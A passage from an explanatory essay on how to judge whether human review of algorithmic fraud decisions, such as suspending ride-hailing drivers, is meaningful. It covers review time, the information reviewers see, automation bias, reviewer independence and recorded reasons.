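The length of a review is more telling when compared with the amount of material the reviewer had to read. Someone who upholds a suspension 20 seconds after opening a three-page statement has not read it. Short reviews are a warning sign, but some errors, such as a complaint filed against the wrong driver, take only seconds to confirm. Long reviews may just mean that reviewers leave files open while they do something else.

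A long wait doesn't show that a company reviewed a driver's appeal carefully, because the appeal can sit in a queue for three weeks before a reviewer spends four minutes on it.

#### Information beyond the score

A reviewer who sees only "suspected detour: high risk" can do little except agree or guess. Even the full data behind the score may not be enough, as the students in Switzerland found. Reviewers need to know what the system considered and what it left out, and to be able to ask the affected person about the missing information.

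If, according to the records, reviewers almost never open a document or contact a driver, they are probably relying on the score. Skipping these steps isn't always a fault, because a reviewer can sometimes see the mistake in the original data, for instance when a location trace puts a car in the middle of a river. Opening a document also doesn't prove that the reviewer thought about it.

Some information can make a reviewer's decision worse. The driver's explanation and a map of roadworks bear on whether he committed fraud, while his photograph mainly invites prejudice. The order in which reviewers see information also matters. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports experiments in which wrong advice from an AI system damaged people's judgement more when they saw it before making up their own minds. A company could therefore show reviewers the driver's account first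 and the fraud score only after they have recorded a provisional view.

#### Independence

If a reviewer reports to the manager responsible for reducing fraud, every driver she reinstates could count against that manager. She therefore has a reason to leave suspensions in place, even if she has full authority to lift them. The same problem arises when people review decisions they made themselves, or when their bonus depends on how few they reverse.

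An organisation chart shows some of this but can be misleading. An outside firm looks independent but may worry about losing its contract if it reverses too many of the company's decisions. An employee with a secure job might be more willing to reverse them. A better test is how often courts or tribunals overturn decisions that the reviewers upheld. If they overturn most of them, something is wrong with the reviews. But this test exaggerates the problem if mainly people with strong cases go to court, and it can miss the problem if hardly anyone can afford to go.

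Independent reviewers should still have to answer for their work. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites research in which people showed less automation bias when they were accountable to others.

#### A record of reasons

A reviewer should write down what she looked at, what she concluded and what evidence would have changed her mind. "We carefully reviewed your account and the decision stands" is a placebic explanation, because it gives no reason for the decision. If the same sentence appears in hundreds of files, the reviewers may not have considered the cases separately.

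However, identical reasons can be legitimate. If a closed bridge forced 200 drivers to take a longer route on the same day, all 200 files should give the same reason for lifting the suspension. Varied wording proves even less, since a language model can write a different paragraph for every driver without anyone reading the files. The way to test a stated reason is to compare it with the evidence and with how the reviewer treated similar drivers.

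The record also protects the reviewer. Green warns that agencies and vendors can use human oversight to shift the blame for an algorithm's faults onto the junior staff who check it. If the file shows that a reviewer had four minutes and saw only a score, it is much harder to blame her for missing the closed bridge.

Records are most useful when somebody reads many of them together. If 30 drivers win their appeals because of the same bridge, the company can correct the map its software uses and go back to the drivers it suspended for the same reason who never appealed. When tribunals ruled against Robodebt, the department corrected only the debts of the people who had appealed.
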